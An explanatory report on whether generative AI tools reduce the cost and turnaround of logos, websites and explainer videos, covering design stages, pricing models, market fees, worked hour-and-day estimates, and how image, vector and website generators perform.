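# Will generative AI cut the cost and turnaround of professional graphic and web design?

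## What does a client pay for in a logo, a website or an explainer video?

Graphic designers arrange words, pictures, colour and space to communicate something for a client. Web designers apply the same skills to pages that people read and use on a screen, and motion designers apply them to moving pictures. Businesses buy this work from freelancers, small studios and large agencies. Since the early 2020s they have also been able to get much of it from generative AI, software that produces pictures, text, code or video from a written request. Many designers now use this software too. It is not obvious whether it makes professional design cheaper and quicker for clients, because they pay for a good deal besides the drawing.

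A logo is a mark that people recognise an organisation by. The designer normally supplies it as a vector file, which stores the drawing as shapes and curves, so a printer can enlarge it to the size of a shopfront without losing quality. A website is a set of linked pages and the code that makes them work. An explainer video is an animation, usually about a minute long, that presents a product or an idea.

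In each case the client pays for a deliverable, meaning the finished files. Cost here means the hours and tools the designer needs to produce them, while the fee is what the client pays. Turnaround is the calendar time from agreed brief to accepted deliverable, including any waiting.

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from text or other pictures, and a video generator does the same for moving images. A layout generator arranges text, images and controls into a page and often writes the code too. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software on its own. How much time or money each of these tools can save depends on which part of a design job it speeds up.

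### From brief to hand-off

A job begins with the brief, the client's statement of what they want, for whom, by when and within what limits. AIGA's *Design Business + Ethics* (2009), a handbook from the US professional association for designers, advises clients to rank their objectives and audiences by priority, decide how they will measure success, and explain who in the company has to approve the work. It also warns that "a brief is not a blueprint", because the designer has to work out how to meet the objectives.

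Next, the designer researches the company, its customers and its competitors. The effort depends on how hard the subject is to understand. When the blockchain company Solana ordered a video about its "Proof of History" technology, the animators found very little documentation and spent a long time learning what they had to explain, according to Yans Media's *How Much Does an Explainer Video Cost in 2026?*. A thirty-second animation costs much more than half as much as a sixty-second one because the studio has to do the same research, find a concept and invent a visual style for either.

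The designer then proposes concepts. For a logo, these are sketches; for a website, sample layouts of the main pages; and for a video, a script and a storyboard, which is a series of drawings showing what happens in each scene. A one-minute script is only about 150 words long, but Yans Media considers it often the hardest part of making the video. Nearly all the work up to this point is the designer and client deciding what to make.

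Production turns the chosen concept into usable files. The logo designer redraws the sketch as a clean vector file and prepares versions in colour, in black and white and at small sizes. Website production means building the pages, writing code, adding the text and pictures and testing the result on different screens. For a video, illustrators draw the scenes, an actor records the voiceover, animators add movement and a sound engineer adds music and effects. Production also involves some design decisions. Yans Media says that making a cartoon character walk is easy, but making it look convincingly sad is much harder. An animator who manages it has made many small judgements that aren't in the brief.

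Then the client comments and the designer changes the work. This cycle, called a revision round, includes the client's decisions, the designer's work and the waiting in between. The software company Filestage surveyed 366 advertising and marketing professionals in 2023 and found that a piece of content took eight days on average to win approval, as MediaPost's *The Creative Foodchain* reported. Each piece went through 3.2 to 3.7 versions, depending on the type of company. Marketers spent about 20 minutes evaluating each piece, and account managers, the slowest group, spent 37. Most of the eight days must therefore have gone on something other than looking at the work, and 71% of respondents said that waiting for feedback slowed the process. StreamWork's *Creative Teams Are Losing Up to One Full Day Each Workweek* (2026) presents an October 2025 survey of 500 US marketing and advertising workers,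 in which 85% said that approvals regularly overran the planned timeline.

Both companies sell approval software, so they have an interest in making approvals look slow. Their respondents also handled marketing material in general, not just logos and websites. Still, slow approval is an old complaint, and AIGA, which sells no such software, lists timely decisions among the client's main duties.

Studios ask the client to sign off each stage before starting the next, even though this lengthens the schedule, because late changes cost much more than early ones. In *How Much Does an Explainer Video Cost in 2026?*, Blasco (2026), who co-founded the animation studio Yum Yum Videos, gives the example of a client who changes one sentence of the script. The change is trivial while the script is still a document. Once the studio has animated the scene, it may require a new storyboard section, new illustrations,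 new animation and another voice recording, and ten seconds of such rework can add $2,000 or more. Yans Media estimates that changing the script after the voiceover has been recorded and animation has begun can cost 70–100% of the original fee.

At hand-off, the designer delivers the final files or puts the website live. Clients are sometimes surprised that they don't also receive unused concepts and working files. *What Designers Charge*, by the professional design body RGD, describes a practice in Canada where the client pays for the deliverables in the estimate and the designer keeps everything else unless they have negotiated otherwise. Some video studios charge 30–50% of the project price for the source files, according to Yans Media.

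How much AI can help depends heavily on how the hours divide among these stages, which seems to differ by product. AIGA argues that the bulk of the work in graphic design may well come at the start of a project, before any final artwork exists, though it says this as part of a case against unpaid design contests and offers no measurements. Estimates from video producers put most of the work in production. Yans Media assigns 15–20% of a typical budget to research, script and storyboard, 60–70% to style, voice and animation, and 10–15% to sound, revisions and delivery. B2W's *How Much Does an Explainer Video Cost in 2026?* counts at least 100 hours of work for a basic custom minute, with about 10 for voice and music and the rest split equally among concept, graphics and animation. On either estimate, a tool that speeds up only production could affect a larger share of the work on a video than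 on a logo.

### Four ways of setting the fee

In July 2026 an anonymous designer with 15 years' experience complained to the trade magazine Creative Boom that production, which they had become brilliant at, "is becoming the cheap part". In *If AI production is making production cheaper*, May (2026) collected replies from other designers, most of whom advised selling judgement and direction instead. That advice is easier to follow under some pricing methods than others.

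Hourly billing ties the fee directly to cost. DesignRush's *Graphic Design Cost in 2026* explains that it suits short tasks, ongoing support and jobs whose scope is likely to change. The client bears the risk of slow work. If the designer becomes faster, the bill shrinks without negotiation, unless the hourly rate rises. It could rise, because designers set their rates largely by looking at what others charge. Nuria Quero, a virtual and augmented reality designer, told May (2023), in *Creative freelancers reveal their rates and share top tips*, that she had begun by asking a friend who was already freelancing.

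Under a fixed fee, designer and client agree one price for defined deliverables. Jon Beres, a graphic designer quoted in Rasmussen University's *Freelance Graphic Design Rates*, likes the certainty this gives both sides and the chance to build in some padding for revisions. The designer bears the risk of overruns. Jonathan Selikoff, interviewed by Airey in *How 20 designers charge their clients*, blames an overrun on his own underpricing or inefficiency and does not think the client should suffer for it. A freelancer in Contra's *Freelance Web Designer Costs* quoted $1,800 for an online shop, worked on it for two months because the client kept changing the products, and earned less than the minimum wage. Some designers therefore charge a flat fee for the core of the job and bill extras by the hour. But a designer who finishes a fixed-fee job in half the expected time still collects the full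 fee, at least until a competitor quotes less.

A subscription buys access to designers for a flat monthly fee. ManyPixels' *10 Best design subscription services in 2026 (ranked)* (2026) explains that the client puts requests into a queue and the designers work through them one or two at a time, with unlimited revisions. Prices listed in August 2026 included $449 a month at the low end and $1,995 for a plan with web design. Designjoy's *Design subscriptions for everyone* lists a more expensive service at $4,995 a month, with one request at a time and delivery in 48 hours on average. ManyPixels, a competitor, estimates in *13 Best unlimited graphic design services in 2026* that Designjoy's single designer can handle five to eight requests a month, which works out at roughly $625 to $1,000 each. If AI helped that designer complete ten a month, the price per request would fall to about $500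 even if the monthly fee stayed the same.

Value pricing bases the fee on what the work is worth to the client, not on hours. Designer Daily gives the example of a website redesign that an agency might ordinarily sell for £8,000. If the client's current site is losing £200,000 a year in missed sales, the agency might ask £25,000 for the same deliverables. One illustrator surveyed for Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* said that "the price scales to the value" and that art for a small band's T-shirt should not cost what Apple pays. Promethean Research's *Pricing Models Follow Agency Archetypes* (2026) found that the share of surveyed digital agencies using value pricing had fallen to 18% in 2025. Value pricing had also underperformed the more standard models, though Designer Daily regards it as the future. Most agencies combined hourly billing, project fees and retainers, which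 are regular payments for continuing access.

Cost, fee and turnaround can thus change independently. For the freelancer with the online shop, cost rose while the fee stayed the same. A client who pays a rush fee gets a shorter turnaround, though the job may take as many hours as before, or more. If production becomes cheaper, the client benefits only to the extent that the pricing method or competition leads the designer to lower the fee. Economists call the share of the saving that reaches the buyer the pass-through.

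### Fees and delivery times in 2026

Good public data on design fees are scarce. AIGA and the business magazine Fast Company opened a pricing survey in early 2026 to make the market more transparent. Most available figures come from companies that sell design and describe the market in ways that make their own services look good.

VistaPrint, which runs an online logo maker, lists logo prices of under $300 for software and entry-level freelancers, $300 to $2,500 for experienced freelancers and contests, and about $2,500 to over $10,000 for agencies. The top of the market is hard to define because large fees rarely buy a logo alone. Mojomox's *How much should a logo cost in 2026?* gives $5,000 to $150,000 for established or investor-funded companies, often including a website and basic brand materials. Delivery times for logos are harder to find than fees. Penji's *The Best Design Subscription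 services for Startups in 2026* gives two to four weeks for agency design work in general, and 24 to 48 hours for a subscription such as Penji's own. The comparison favors subscriptions because the 48 hours covers delivery of one request, before the client comments on it.

Website estimates differ more, partly because websites themselves vary so widely. KrishaWeb's *How Much Does a Website Cost in 2026?* lists prices from $20 a month for a do-it-yourself builder to $250,000 or more for a large company's custom site, and gives $3,000 to $15,000 as the realistic range for most small businesses. Mandy Web Design expects a full-service agency to take 10 to 16 weeks to build a local firm's brochure site, the simplest kind. WebsiteSetup's *Small Business Website Costs (What to Expect in 2026)* puts agency prices at $5,000 to $15,000 and the average time for professional development at four to eight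 weeks.

The best evidence concerns explainer videos, because two studios sent other studios a single brief and recorded the replies. Blasco's team contacted 125 companies in July 2026 and received 61 usable quotes for a custom 60-second animation. The quotes ranged from $2,800 to $27,000, with a median of $9,680 and a median timeline of seven weeks. Yans Media, asking anonymously, collected 110 quotes between $950 and $250,000. They averaged $8,746, but would average about $6,500 without the $250,000 quote. US studios in this survey averaged $12,667 and European ones $5,662. Yans Media also compared what studios at different prices had produced, and often could barely tell a $7,000 studio's work from a $20,000 one's. That finding suits Yans Media, whose production team is in Armenia, but it fits the wide scatter in both sets of quotes.

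| Product | Who makes it | Typical fee | Typical delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | Logo maker or entry-level freelancer | Under $300 | Client's own time with a logo maker | VistaPrint |
| Logo | Experienced freelancer or contest | $300–2,500 | Varies widely | VistaPrint; Penji |
| Logo | Agency | $2,500 to over $10,000 | 2–4 weeks | VistaPrint; Penji |
| Brochure website | Client, with a template | $200–500 a year | 1–2 weeks | Mandy Web Design |
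| Brochure website | Freelancer | $1,200–3,500 | 3–6 weeks | Mandy Web Design |
| Brochure website | Small agency | $3,000–8,000 | 6–10 weeks | Mandy Web Design |
| Brochure website | Full-service agency | $8,000 to over $20,000 | 10–16 weeks | Mandy Web Design |
| One-minute explainer | Client, with an AI or template tool | $39 a month (median paid plan) | Client's own time | Blasco |
| One-minute explainer | Freelancer | $1,200–5,400 | No common figure | Blasco |
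| One-minute explainer | Studio | $2,800–27,000 (median $9,680) | 7 weeks (median) | Blasco |

The prices in the cheapest rows leave out the client's labour. The buyer of a $39 tool still has to write the script, choose among the results and put the pieces together. Yans Media already sells a middle option, AI-assisted videos that its own team finishes by hand, for $3,500 to $5,500. Its fully handmade videos cost $5,500 to $8,500.

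### The arithmetic of hours and days

Two formulas are enough to see what a faster tool does to a project. For hours of work:

New hours = the sum over all stages of (old hours ÷ that stage's speed-up) + added checking time

A stage that the tool does not affect has a speed-up of 1. Checking time covers whatever the designer now spends inspecting and repairing what the software produced. For the calendar:

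Turnaround = working time + (revision rounds × waiting time per round)

In an invented example, a job takes 20 hours. An AI tool makes production four times faster but doesn't change the other stages, and the designer spends one extra hour checking its output.

| Stage | Old hours | Speed-up | New hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and research | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Production | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Revision | 4 | 1 | 4 |
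| Hand-off | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Added checking | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 20 | | 15 |

The job now takes 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%, although the tool is four times as fast as the designer at production. A faster tool would not help much, because 13 hours would remain even if production took no time, limiting the saving to 35%. Checking can also cancel the saving entirely. The tool saves six hours of production, so six hours of inspection and repair would bring the total back to 20.

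Turnaround barely changes. Suppose there are three revision rounds, the designer waits three days for comments in each, and a working day has eight hours. Three days is a little slow but plausible, since Filestage's eight days and three to four versions imply a little over two days per version. The old job took 2.5 days of work and 9 of waiting, or 11.5 in all. The new one takes just under 1.9 days of work and the same 9 of waiting, or about 10.9, so the client gets the logo about half a day sooner. Dropping one revision round would save three days without AI, which is more than the designer's entire working time on the job.

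The result depends on the mix of stages. With the same invented speed-up, the 60 hours of graphics and animation in B2W's 100-hour video become 15, the other 40 stay the same, and five hours of checking bring the total to 60, a saving of 40%. The calendar formula also rests on the generous assumption that the designer works on nothing else until the job is finished. Real studios work for several clients at once, and Blasco notes that a small studio's timeline may depend on its current workload. Faster production could also shorten the queue of jobs, unless the studio fills the freed hours with more orders.

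The client's saving depends on how the job is priced. If the designer bills by the hour at an assumed, unchanged rate of $60, cutting the job from 20 hours to 15 lowers the client's bill from $1,200 to $900, and the client gets the whole saving. With a fixed fee of $1,200, the client saves nothing and the designer's earnings rise from $60 to $80 an hour. If a rival's offer then pushes the fee down to $1,050, the client gets half of the saving.

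## How do image generators change the making of a logo?

The hypothetical tool in the example above speeds up production. An image generator speeds up an earlier part of a logo job, when the designer sketches ideas and throws most of them away. It can draw fifty ideas in about 15 minutes, but they are pictures, and turning one into a logo takes hours more.

### From a request to a picture

Most image generators have three parts: an encoder, a network that builds the picture, and a decoder. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba described all three parts of its model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

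The encoder is a language model that also accepts pictures. It converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning. With those numbers as a guide, the second network builds the picture out of random noise. Engineers train such a network by mixing noise into real pictures in known proportions:

Noisy picture = (1 − t) × clean picture + t × noise

A picture has no noise at t = 0 and is entirely noise at t = 1. The network learns to estimate, at every level of t, what to remove to recover the clean picture. To make a new picture, the software starts at t = 1 and removes a little noise at a time. The full Qwen model does this in 40 steps. A faster version needs 4, and the Qwen team considers its pictures comparable.

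The model does all of this on a compressed grid, because there are too many pixels to handle directly. The grid is 16 times smaller in each direction, so a picture 2,048 pixels wide and high becomes 128 cells by 128, each holding 64 numbers. The decoder then expands the grid into pixels. On ordinary photographs, the new model's compression is as accurate as its predecessor's, which shrank pictures only 8 times. It is less accurate on text-heavy pictures, scoring 32.8 decibels against 36.6 on PSNR, a measure of how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel.

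Other generators predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Engineers call the pieces tokens and the method autoregressive. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes ChatGPT's new image generator as autoregressive, unlike OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models, which made pictures by removing noise. The two methods can also be combined. A whiteboard in one of OpenAI's demonstration pictures shows a model predicting tokens, then passing them to a noise-removing stage that produces the pixels.

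It is hard to say which method the best current tools use. *LogicVal* (2026) classes OpenAI's GPT Image as autoregressive, and Qwen-Image and FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs, as noise-removing. But OpenAI declined to specify the method behind Images 2.0, its spring 2026 model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, and Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generation to classify it. People also rate images from both companies' models most highly. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 models on a ten-point scale. GPT Image 2 averaged 9.10 and Google's Nano Banana 2.0 averaged 8.71, while the best Qwen model averaged 6.99.

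The quality of the request also matters. *DOGS* (Zou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides a logo into eleven kinds of design element, including its subject, enclosing shape, lettering, layout and colours. A one-line brief specifies very few of these, and the rest must be filled in. Qwen's system uses a separate language model to expand short requests before the image generator receives them. A fuller description can improve results substantially. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a deliberately hard test of image models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 with the original requests and 33.0 after a strong language model had rewritten them. A designer who writes a detailed request may get a similar benefit, and has the advantage of having met the client.

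To edit a picture, the user supplies it with an instruction, such as to make a leaf darker. The Qwen model compresses the picture, encodes the instruction and generates a new picture from both. Because it redraws the whole picture, parts that should have stayed the same can shift slightly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the new version makes fewer accidental changes, lets users place comments directly on the picture, and cuts the wait by up to half compared with Images 2.0.

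### Why a picture of a logo is not yet a logo

A generated picture can look like a logo on a screen and still be useless to a sign maker, because it doesn't stay sharp at any size as a vector file does. Images 2.0 produces pictures up to about 2,000 pixels wide. On a three-metre shopfront sign, each pixel would be 1.5 millimetres wide and the edges of the letters would look ragged.

The same mark may also have to work as a browser icon 16 pixels wide. Each pixel of the icon then represents a square of the original about 125 pixels wide, so thin lines and small words disappear. Designers usually remove detail for the small version or draw a separate one. They also prepare a single-colour version for rubber stamps, engraving and cheap printing. This version can't use the gradients and shadows that make a generated mark look solid on screen, and sometimes little of the design remains without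 them.

A lasting logo is part of a brand system, the rules for logo, colour, type and imagery that keep an organisation's materials consistent. The printer needs exact colour values. The company needs a typeface it can license for its website and letterhead, but the letters in a generated image may not come from any typeface.

Image generators may also misspell the text in a logo. The Next Web reports that OpenAI claimed about 99% accuracy for text in Images 2.0. Other tests give lower figures, though they involve more text than a logo contains. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) introduces a generator with openly published training methods. It got 87.5% of words right in pictures with two to five pieces of text, with accuracy falling from 89.2% for two pieces to 85.7% for five. In *WeGenBench* (2026), GPT Image 2 included 85% of the requested characters, but only 52% of the characters in its pictures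 matched the request. The others could be misspellings or words nobody asked for.

Misspelled text is now a fairly minor problem in logos. The name is usually one to three words long, anyone can spot a wrong letter, and another attempt costs a few cents. Getting the shape and spacing of the letters right is harder. A "W" and an "A" have to sit closer together than an "H" and an "O", or the gaps look uneven.

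Netflix adapts the title lettering of films for other countries. *LoGAN* (Yuan, Cheng and Klein, 2026) describes a system for this task that draws each letter separately, spaces the letters by typographic rules and traces the result into vectors. A professional font designer judged 52.9% of the system's 700 logos ready for production. The designer judged none of the logos from the original Nano Banana, Google's 2025 image generator, ready. In a smaller set of 80 logos, Nano Banana produced the right text only 19 times.

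That comparison makes the Netflix system look somewhat better than it should. Matching existing lettering in Korean or Greek is harder than giving a new company's name a pleasant style, only one designer judged the results, and Google's later models are much better. On GenOlympiad, which covers much more than lettering, the original Nano Banana scored 5.5 and Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9. Still, nearly half the logos from a system made specifically for lettering needed more work.

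### Tracing the picture or writing the code

One way to produce the vector file is with tracing software, which finds areas of similar colour in a picture and fits curves around their edges. The result may look right, but as *VFIG* (2026) explains, it consists of loose curves instead of editable boxes, arrows and text. Correcting a letter in a traced word therefore means redrawing its outline instead of retyping it.

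Alternatively, a language model can write the drawing as code. SVG, the standard vector format on the web, is text, and one line can give a circle's centre, radius and colour. A model that wrote good SVG would produce a file with one object for each meaningful part of the drawing. *SVGenius* (2025) tested 22 language models on 2,377 questions and tasks about understanding, editing and generating SVG. The commercial models did better than the open ones, but every model did worse as the drawings became more complex.

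The most detailed comparison is by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Pixels, Different Documents*. They converted 211 vector drawings to small pixel pictures and had twelve programs turn the pictures back into vectors. For 93 of the drawings, they also defined 635 edits, such as moving, deleting or recolouring a part, and checked by computer whether a user could make each edit after selecting the part with a single click. Some of these drawings were their own, made with many groups and overlapping parts, and the rest were emoji and icons.

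| Program | Method | Match with original picture (decibels) | One-click edits, own drawings | One-click edits, emoji and icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector file | Drawn by people | – | 84% | 99% |
| Ideogram | Unpublished | 33.8 | 6% | 25% |
| SuperSVG | Network that predicts curves | 30.0 | 1% | 1% |
| Adobe Illustrator, overlapping shapes | Unpublished | 27.4 | 6% | 28% |
| LayerPeeler | Separates layers, then vectorises | 26.0 | 6% | 25% |
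| VTracer | Tracing | 25.8 | 4% | 26% |
| StarVector-1B | Writes vector code | 17.0 | 0% | 6% |
| OmniSVG-8B | Writes vector code | 12.4 | 0% | 1% |

*The match column gives the result for the researchers' own drawings. Higher is better.*

None of the programs produced files nearly as easy to edit as the originals, partly because they break objects into fragments. The front of a slice in one drawing was a single object in the original but 14 to 81 pieces in the converted files. Fragments explain only part of the gap, though. Even when Zhu and colleagues used software to group the pieces of each part, the best programs allowed only 33% of the edits on the researchers' own drawings and 40% on the emoji and icons. A closer match to the picture didn't help much either. Ideogram's files looked more like the originals than VTracer's but were no easier to edit. Three graphic designers also tried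 edits in Illustrator and had two minutes for each. They finished all of them on the original files and 71% on LayerPeeler's, but only 13% on SuperSVG's, even though SuperSVG matched the pictures most closely of the programs they tried.

Both models that write code did badly. StarVector produced a usable file for only 16 of 173 drawings in the main set, and OmniSVG's files were valid but looked little like the originals. But both are small open models, and the SVGenius results date from 2025, so neither test measures how well today's largest language models draw in code. The conversion task also differs from drawing a new logo from a description. Recraft, which was not among the twelve, sells designers tools that draw from descriptions and export SVG files directly.

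The one-click standard is stricter than real work requires. In a second round, the designers completed 24 of 45 edits on files that had failed it, but rated the effort at 3.6 on average, where 5 meant very hard. Tracing works well for the simplest logos. Potrace, a free program that handles only black and white, reproduced the dark areas of the drawings with 95% overlap. If the chosen concept is a plain one-colour symbol, a designer may only need to trace it and tidy the curves. For anything with overlapping colours or custom lettering, redrawing the logo with the picture as a guide is often quicker.

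### Logo makers and what an attempt costs

A traditional online logo maker assembles a logo from ready-made parts instead of generating a picture. The customer types a name and chooses an industry, and the software combines an icon from its library with a typeface, colours and a layout. Because the letters are real type, the spelling is right and the file can be a clean vector, but other customers can choose the same icon.

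A true generator makes a new drawing for each request. The distinction between logo makers and generators has become less clear, because many logo makers have added generators. Creativepool's *Why Hire a Designer When AI Can Create a Logo in Seconds?* describes how customers of the website builder Wix can now generate a logo in conversation, separate it into components, change the fonts and colours, and export finished files. Adobe Express has a tool that turns a description into a logo, and Canva has a similar one.

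VistaPrint's price of under $300 for a software-made logo covers a finished file for a customer. Designers can buy individual attempts much more cheaply.

| Tool | List price per picture | Price of 50 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V4.1, pixels | $0.035 | $1.75 | Recraft |
| Recraft V4.1, vector | $0.08 | $4.00 | Recraft |
| Recraft V4.1 Pro, vector | $0.30 | $15.00 | Recraft |
| GPT Image 2, pixels | $0.04–0.35 | $2.00–17.50 | The Next Web |
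| Tracing an existing picture | $0.01 or $0.04 | $0.50 or $2.00 | Recraft |

These are Recraft's prices for developers who connect to its software directly. People who use its website can buy a subscription with credits or use a free plan, which doesn't license images for commercial use. OpenAI includes image generation in free ChatGPT accounts, and subscribers who pay $20 a month or more get extra features. For its newer model, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, OpenAI charges the same rate as for GPT Image 2, $30 per million image tokens.

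At these prices the software is a negligible part of the cost, and paying a designer to look at the pictures costs more. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid ten professional designers about $90 an hour to compare generated designs, including logos, posters and flyers. Five of them each compared four pictures per request for 320 requests, which took about 13 hours. That comes to 37 seconds, or about 90 cents, per picture, more than ten times what Recraft charges for a standard vector picture.

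Software can't yet do much of the choosing. Nine programs, all open models or specialised scoring tools, matched the majority choice of designers only slightly more often than chance. Even a program trained on the designers' choices picked the preferred picture in only 61% of pairs, against an estimated 74% for a single designer. The designers agreed with each other only moderately, about as much as people ranking sushi or films do, which suggests that a client would not always pick the same logo as the designer.

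### A worked logo project

Suppose a small company orders a logo from a freelance designer who charges $60 an hour. The designer presents three concepts, the client chooses one, and the designer revises it twice. Nobody seems to have published reliable measurements of how long each stage takes, so the hours in the table are assumptions.

| Stage | Hours by hand | Hours with a generator |
|---|---|---|
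| Brief and research | 4 | 4 |
| Sketching or generating concepts | 7 | 1.5 |
| Selecting and presenting three | 1 | 1.5 |
| Redrawing the chosen one as a vector file | 4 | 4 |
| Two revision rounds | 4 | 3 |
| Versions and hand-off | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 16 |

With the generator, the designer writes several detailed prompts and generates 50 vector concepts, which cost $4 at current prices. The standard version of Recraft's previous model takes about 15 seconds per concept, according to ImagineArt's *Recraft V4*, so generating all 50 would take under 13 minutes even one at a time. The designer spends the rest of the hour and a half rewriting prompts that produced dull or unsuitable results.

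Looking through all 50 concepts takes half an hour at the pace of the designers in *TASTE*. Those designers flagged about 10% of pictures for major elements unrelated to the request and another 35% for minor departures from it. At those rates, the freelancer could expect to discard about five concepts immediately and find something slightly wrong with 17 or 18 more. Comparing the best ones with the brief and with competitors' logos, and preparing three for the client, takes another hour.

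Almost all the time saved is in sketching, which falls from seven hours to one and a half. Revisions get a little shorter because the designer can show the client a different colour or a rounder shape with a quick edit before changing the vector file. The designer still has to find out what the company needs, draw the final version, and prepare it in one colour and at small sizes. The whole job takes 27% less time, so a client who pays by the hour is billed $960 instead of $1,320. Both amounts are within VistaPrint's range for an experienced freelancer.

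The saving depends a good deal on the redrawing. If the generator's own vector file is clean enough to finish in one hour, the job takes 13 hours and the saving rises to 41%. If the designer spends two hours trying to repair a badly fragmented file before giving up and redrawing it, the saving drops to 18%.

Turnaround changes much less. The client has to respond three times, once to choose a concept and once in each of the two revision rounds. If each response takes three days, as in the earlier example, and a working day is eight hours, the old job takes 2.75 days of work and 9 days of waiting. The new job takes 2 days of work and the wait is unchanged, so the client has the logo after 11 days instead of 11.75.

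The designer could save more time by reviewing the concepts with the client in a meeting. When a new variation takes 15 seconds, the client can ask for a simpler symbol and see it during the conversation. If they agree on a concept in the meeting, they avoid one three-day wait and the job takes about 8 days. A designer who sketches by hand can hold such a meeting too, but will have fewer alternatives to offer if the client dislikes all three concepts.

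Cheap concepts can also lengthen the job. Suppose the client, knowing that new concepts cost almost nothing, rejects the first three and asks for another batch. That adds three hours of work and three days of waiting. The designer still saves three hours compared with working by hand, but the logo takes more than 14 days, longer than it took without AI.

### Disposable logos and lasting identities

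A company may not need a designer for some jobs, although the worked project assumes that it does. Even Creativepool, a creative-industry network with an incentive to defend designers, advises against hiring one for a temporary internal project, a rough direction for a pitch, an event or a test of a business idea.

Suppose a charity run needs a logo for a web page, some posters and a set of T-shirts. An organiser could generate three batches of eight vector pictures for about $2 at Recraft's developer prices, choose one within an hour and send it to the printer that afternoon. The organiser skips briefing and redrawing, and waits only if a committee has to approve the choice. The lettering may be slightly uneven and the file awkward to edit, but nobody will need to edit it after the race. For this kind of buyer, AI cuts the fee and the turnaround by far more than in the worked project, where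 they fell by 27% and 6% respectively.

A company that expects to use its logo for twenty years has different concerns, because changing the logo later means replacing it on packaging, vehicles, uniforms and screens. Creativepool points out that a generator won't necessarily warn a client that every competitor already uses the same green, or that the elegant typeface it requested makes it look like three of its rivals. Wix also doesn't guarantee that a generated logo is unique, which matters if the company wants to register it as a trademark.

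Faster sketching saves a smaller share of the work on a larger brand identity. If an agency spends 200 hours on research, strategy, the logo, typefaces, colours and written guidelines, including 20 hours on sketches, a generator that saves 15 of those 20 hours cuts the total by 7.5%. These hours are again an assumption, but fees of up to $150,000 for such projects cover much more than drawing a symbol.

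Many small businesses fall between these cases. A founder might generate a logo to test an idea, keep it when the business succeeds, and then find that the sign maker can't use the file. A designer can redraw the logo, which took four hours, or $240, in the worked project. This is a sensible way to get a logo if the founder still likes it and no competitor has one that looks the same. Otherwise the company has to start again with a brief, and the generated logo has only saved it from paying a designer for an idea that might have failed.

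## How do layout and code generators change the making of a website?

Layout and code generators produce pages that open in a browser, sometimes within five minutes. These pages are closer to a finished product than the picture an image generator gives a logo designer, which someone still has to redraw. On a small-business site, much of the remaining work is connecting the booking system and forms, checking that everything works, and getting text and pictures from the owner.

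### From a request to a working page

Web pages are mostly text files. HTML lists the headings, paragraphs, pictures and buttons; CSS sets their colours, sizes and positions; and JavaScript controls what happens when a visitor clicks. A language model can write all three from a written request, a sketch, a screenshot or a file from a design program.

*State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes VisStateCoder, a system that builds a website from pictures of its pages and a written list of what the site must do. The model first divides each page into regions, such as a header or a row of products, and lists the text and pictures each region needs. It then turns the requirements into workflows, such as opening a product's page when a visitor clicks its card. Before writing any code, it decides which file will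 hold each page. It writes the pages first, then the styles and click behaviour they share.

Next, the software opens the pages in a browser and takes screenshots. It can't judge the result from the code alone, because fonts, screen scaling and the browser's layout rules also affect what a visitor sees (*UI2Code^N*, 2025). VisStateCoder looks for missing text, pictures and links, compares each screenshot with the original picture, and has a model grade the parts of the page. The model may then change only the files connected with a failed check. This cycle runs at most four times.

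In *LiveWorkspace*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct a page by giving the model measurements, instead of the simpler method of showing it a screenshot and asking what is wrong. Their software records the position, size, text and colour of each element in the target picture and in the browser's version, pairs the elements up, and lists the differences. The list might show that a heading is 24 pixels high and should be 32, and where in the code to change it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 out of 100 for copying pages in a single attempt. Several rounds with ordinary screenshots raised the score to 91.8, and the measurements raised it to 93.6. Further rounds therefore add little when a page only has to look right, and they use more computing, as *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) notes about its own system, in which one AI critic examines the page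 and another the code.

Screenshots don't show whether a button works. VisStateCoder never clicks on anything during its checks, so it depends on having planned the connections correctly before writing the code.

### Site builders, design tools and coding agents

A site builder combines templates, an editor and hosting in one subscription. Its AI usually fills in sections from the company's own library, and the owner adjusts them by dragging. Tech.co's *What is the Best AI Website Builder in 2026?* (2026) found that Wix Harmony, an editor launched this year, took about five minutes to generate a site. The ready-made sections generally work from the start, but the owner can't go far beyond what the company provides.

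Design tools such as Framer and Webflow offer finer control over layout and also publish the finished site. Webflow can export the site's code but Framer can't, so a client who leaves Framer has to rebuild the site elsewhere, according to *top 5 ai website builders 2026* (2026). Many designers draw pages in Figma, a separate program, before anyone builds them. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have been able to create and edit Figma files directly since March 2026. They produce an editable design, which someone still has to turn into a website.

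Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor write a website's files, run the site and fix what fails. They can build almost anything that code allows, and the owner can host the site anywhere, but someone then has to maintain the code.

| Tool | Entry price per month | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostinger Horizons | $2.49 | 48-month promotion | Dupple |
| Framer | $10 | No code export; $20 per extra editor | Dupple; *top 5 ai website builders 2026* |
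| Webflow | $15 | Code export available | Dupple |
| Wix Light | $17 | Paid yearly; 2 GB of storage | Playcode |
| Squarespace Basic | $19 | Paid yearly; 10 AI credits, once | Playcode |

These prices come from Dupple's *Best Website Builders in 2026* (2026) and Playcode's *AI Website Builder Pricing* (2026). A working business site usually costs more than the entry price. CostBench's *Webflow vs Wix 2026* (2026) puts the first year on Wix at $438, made up of $348 for the Core plan, $30 for the web address and $60 for basic apps.

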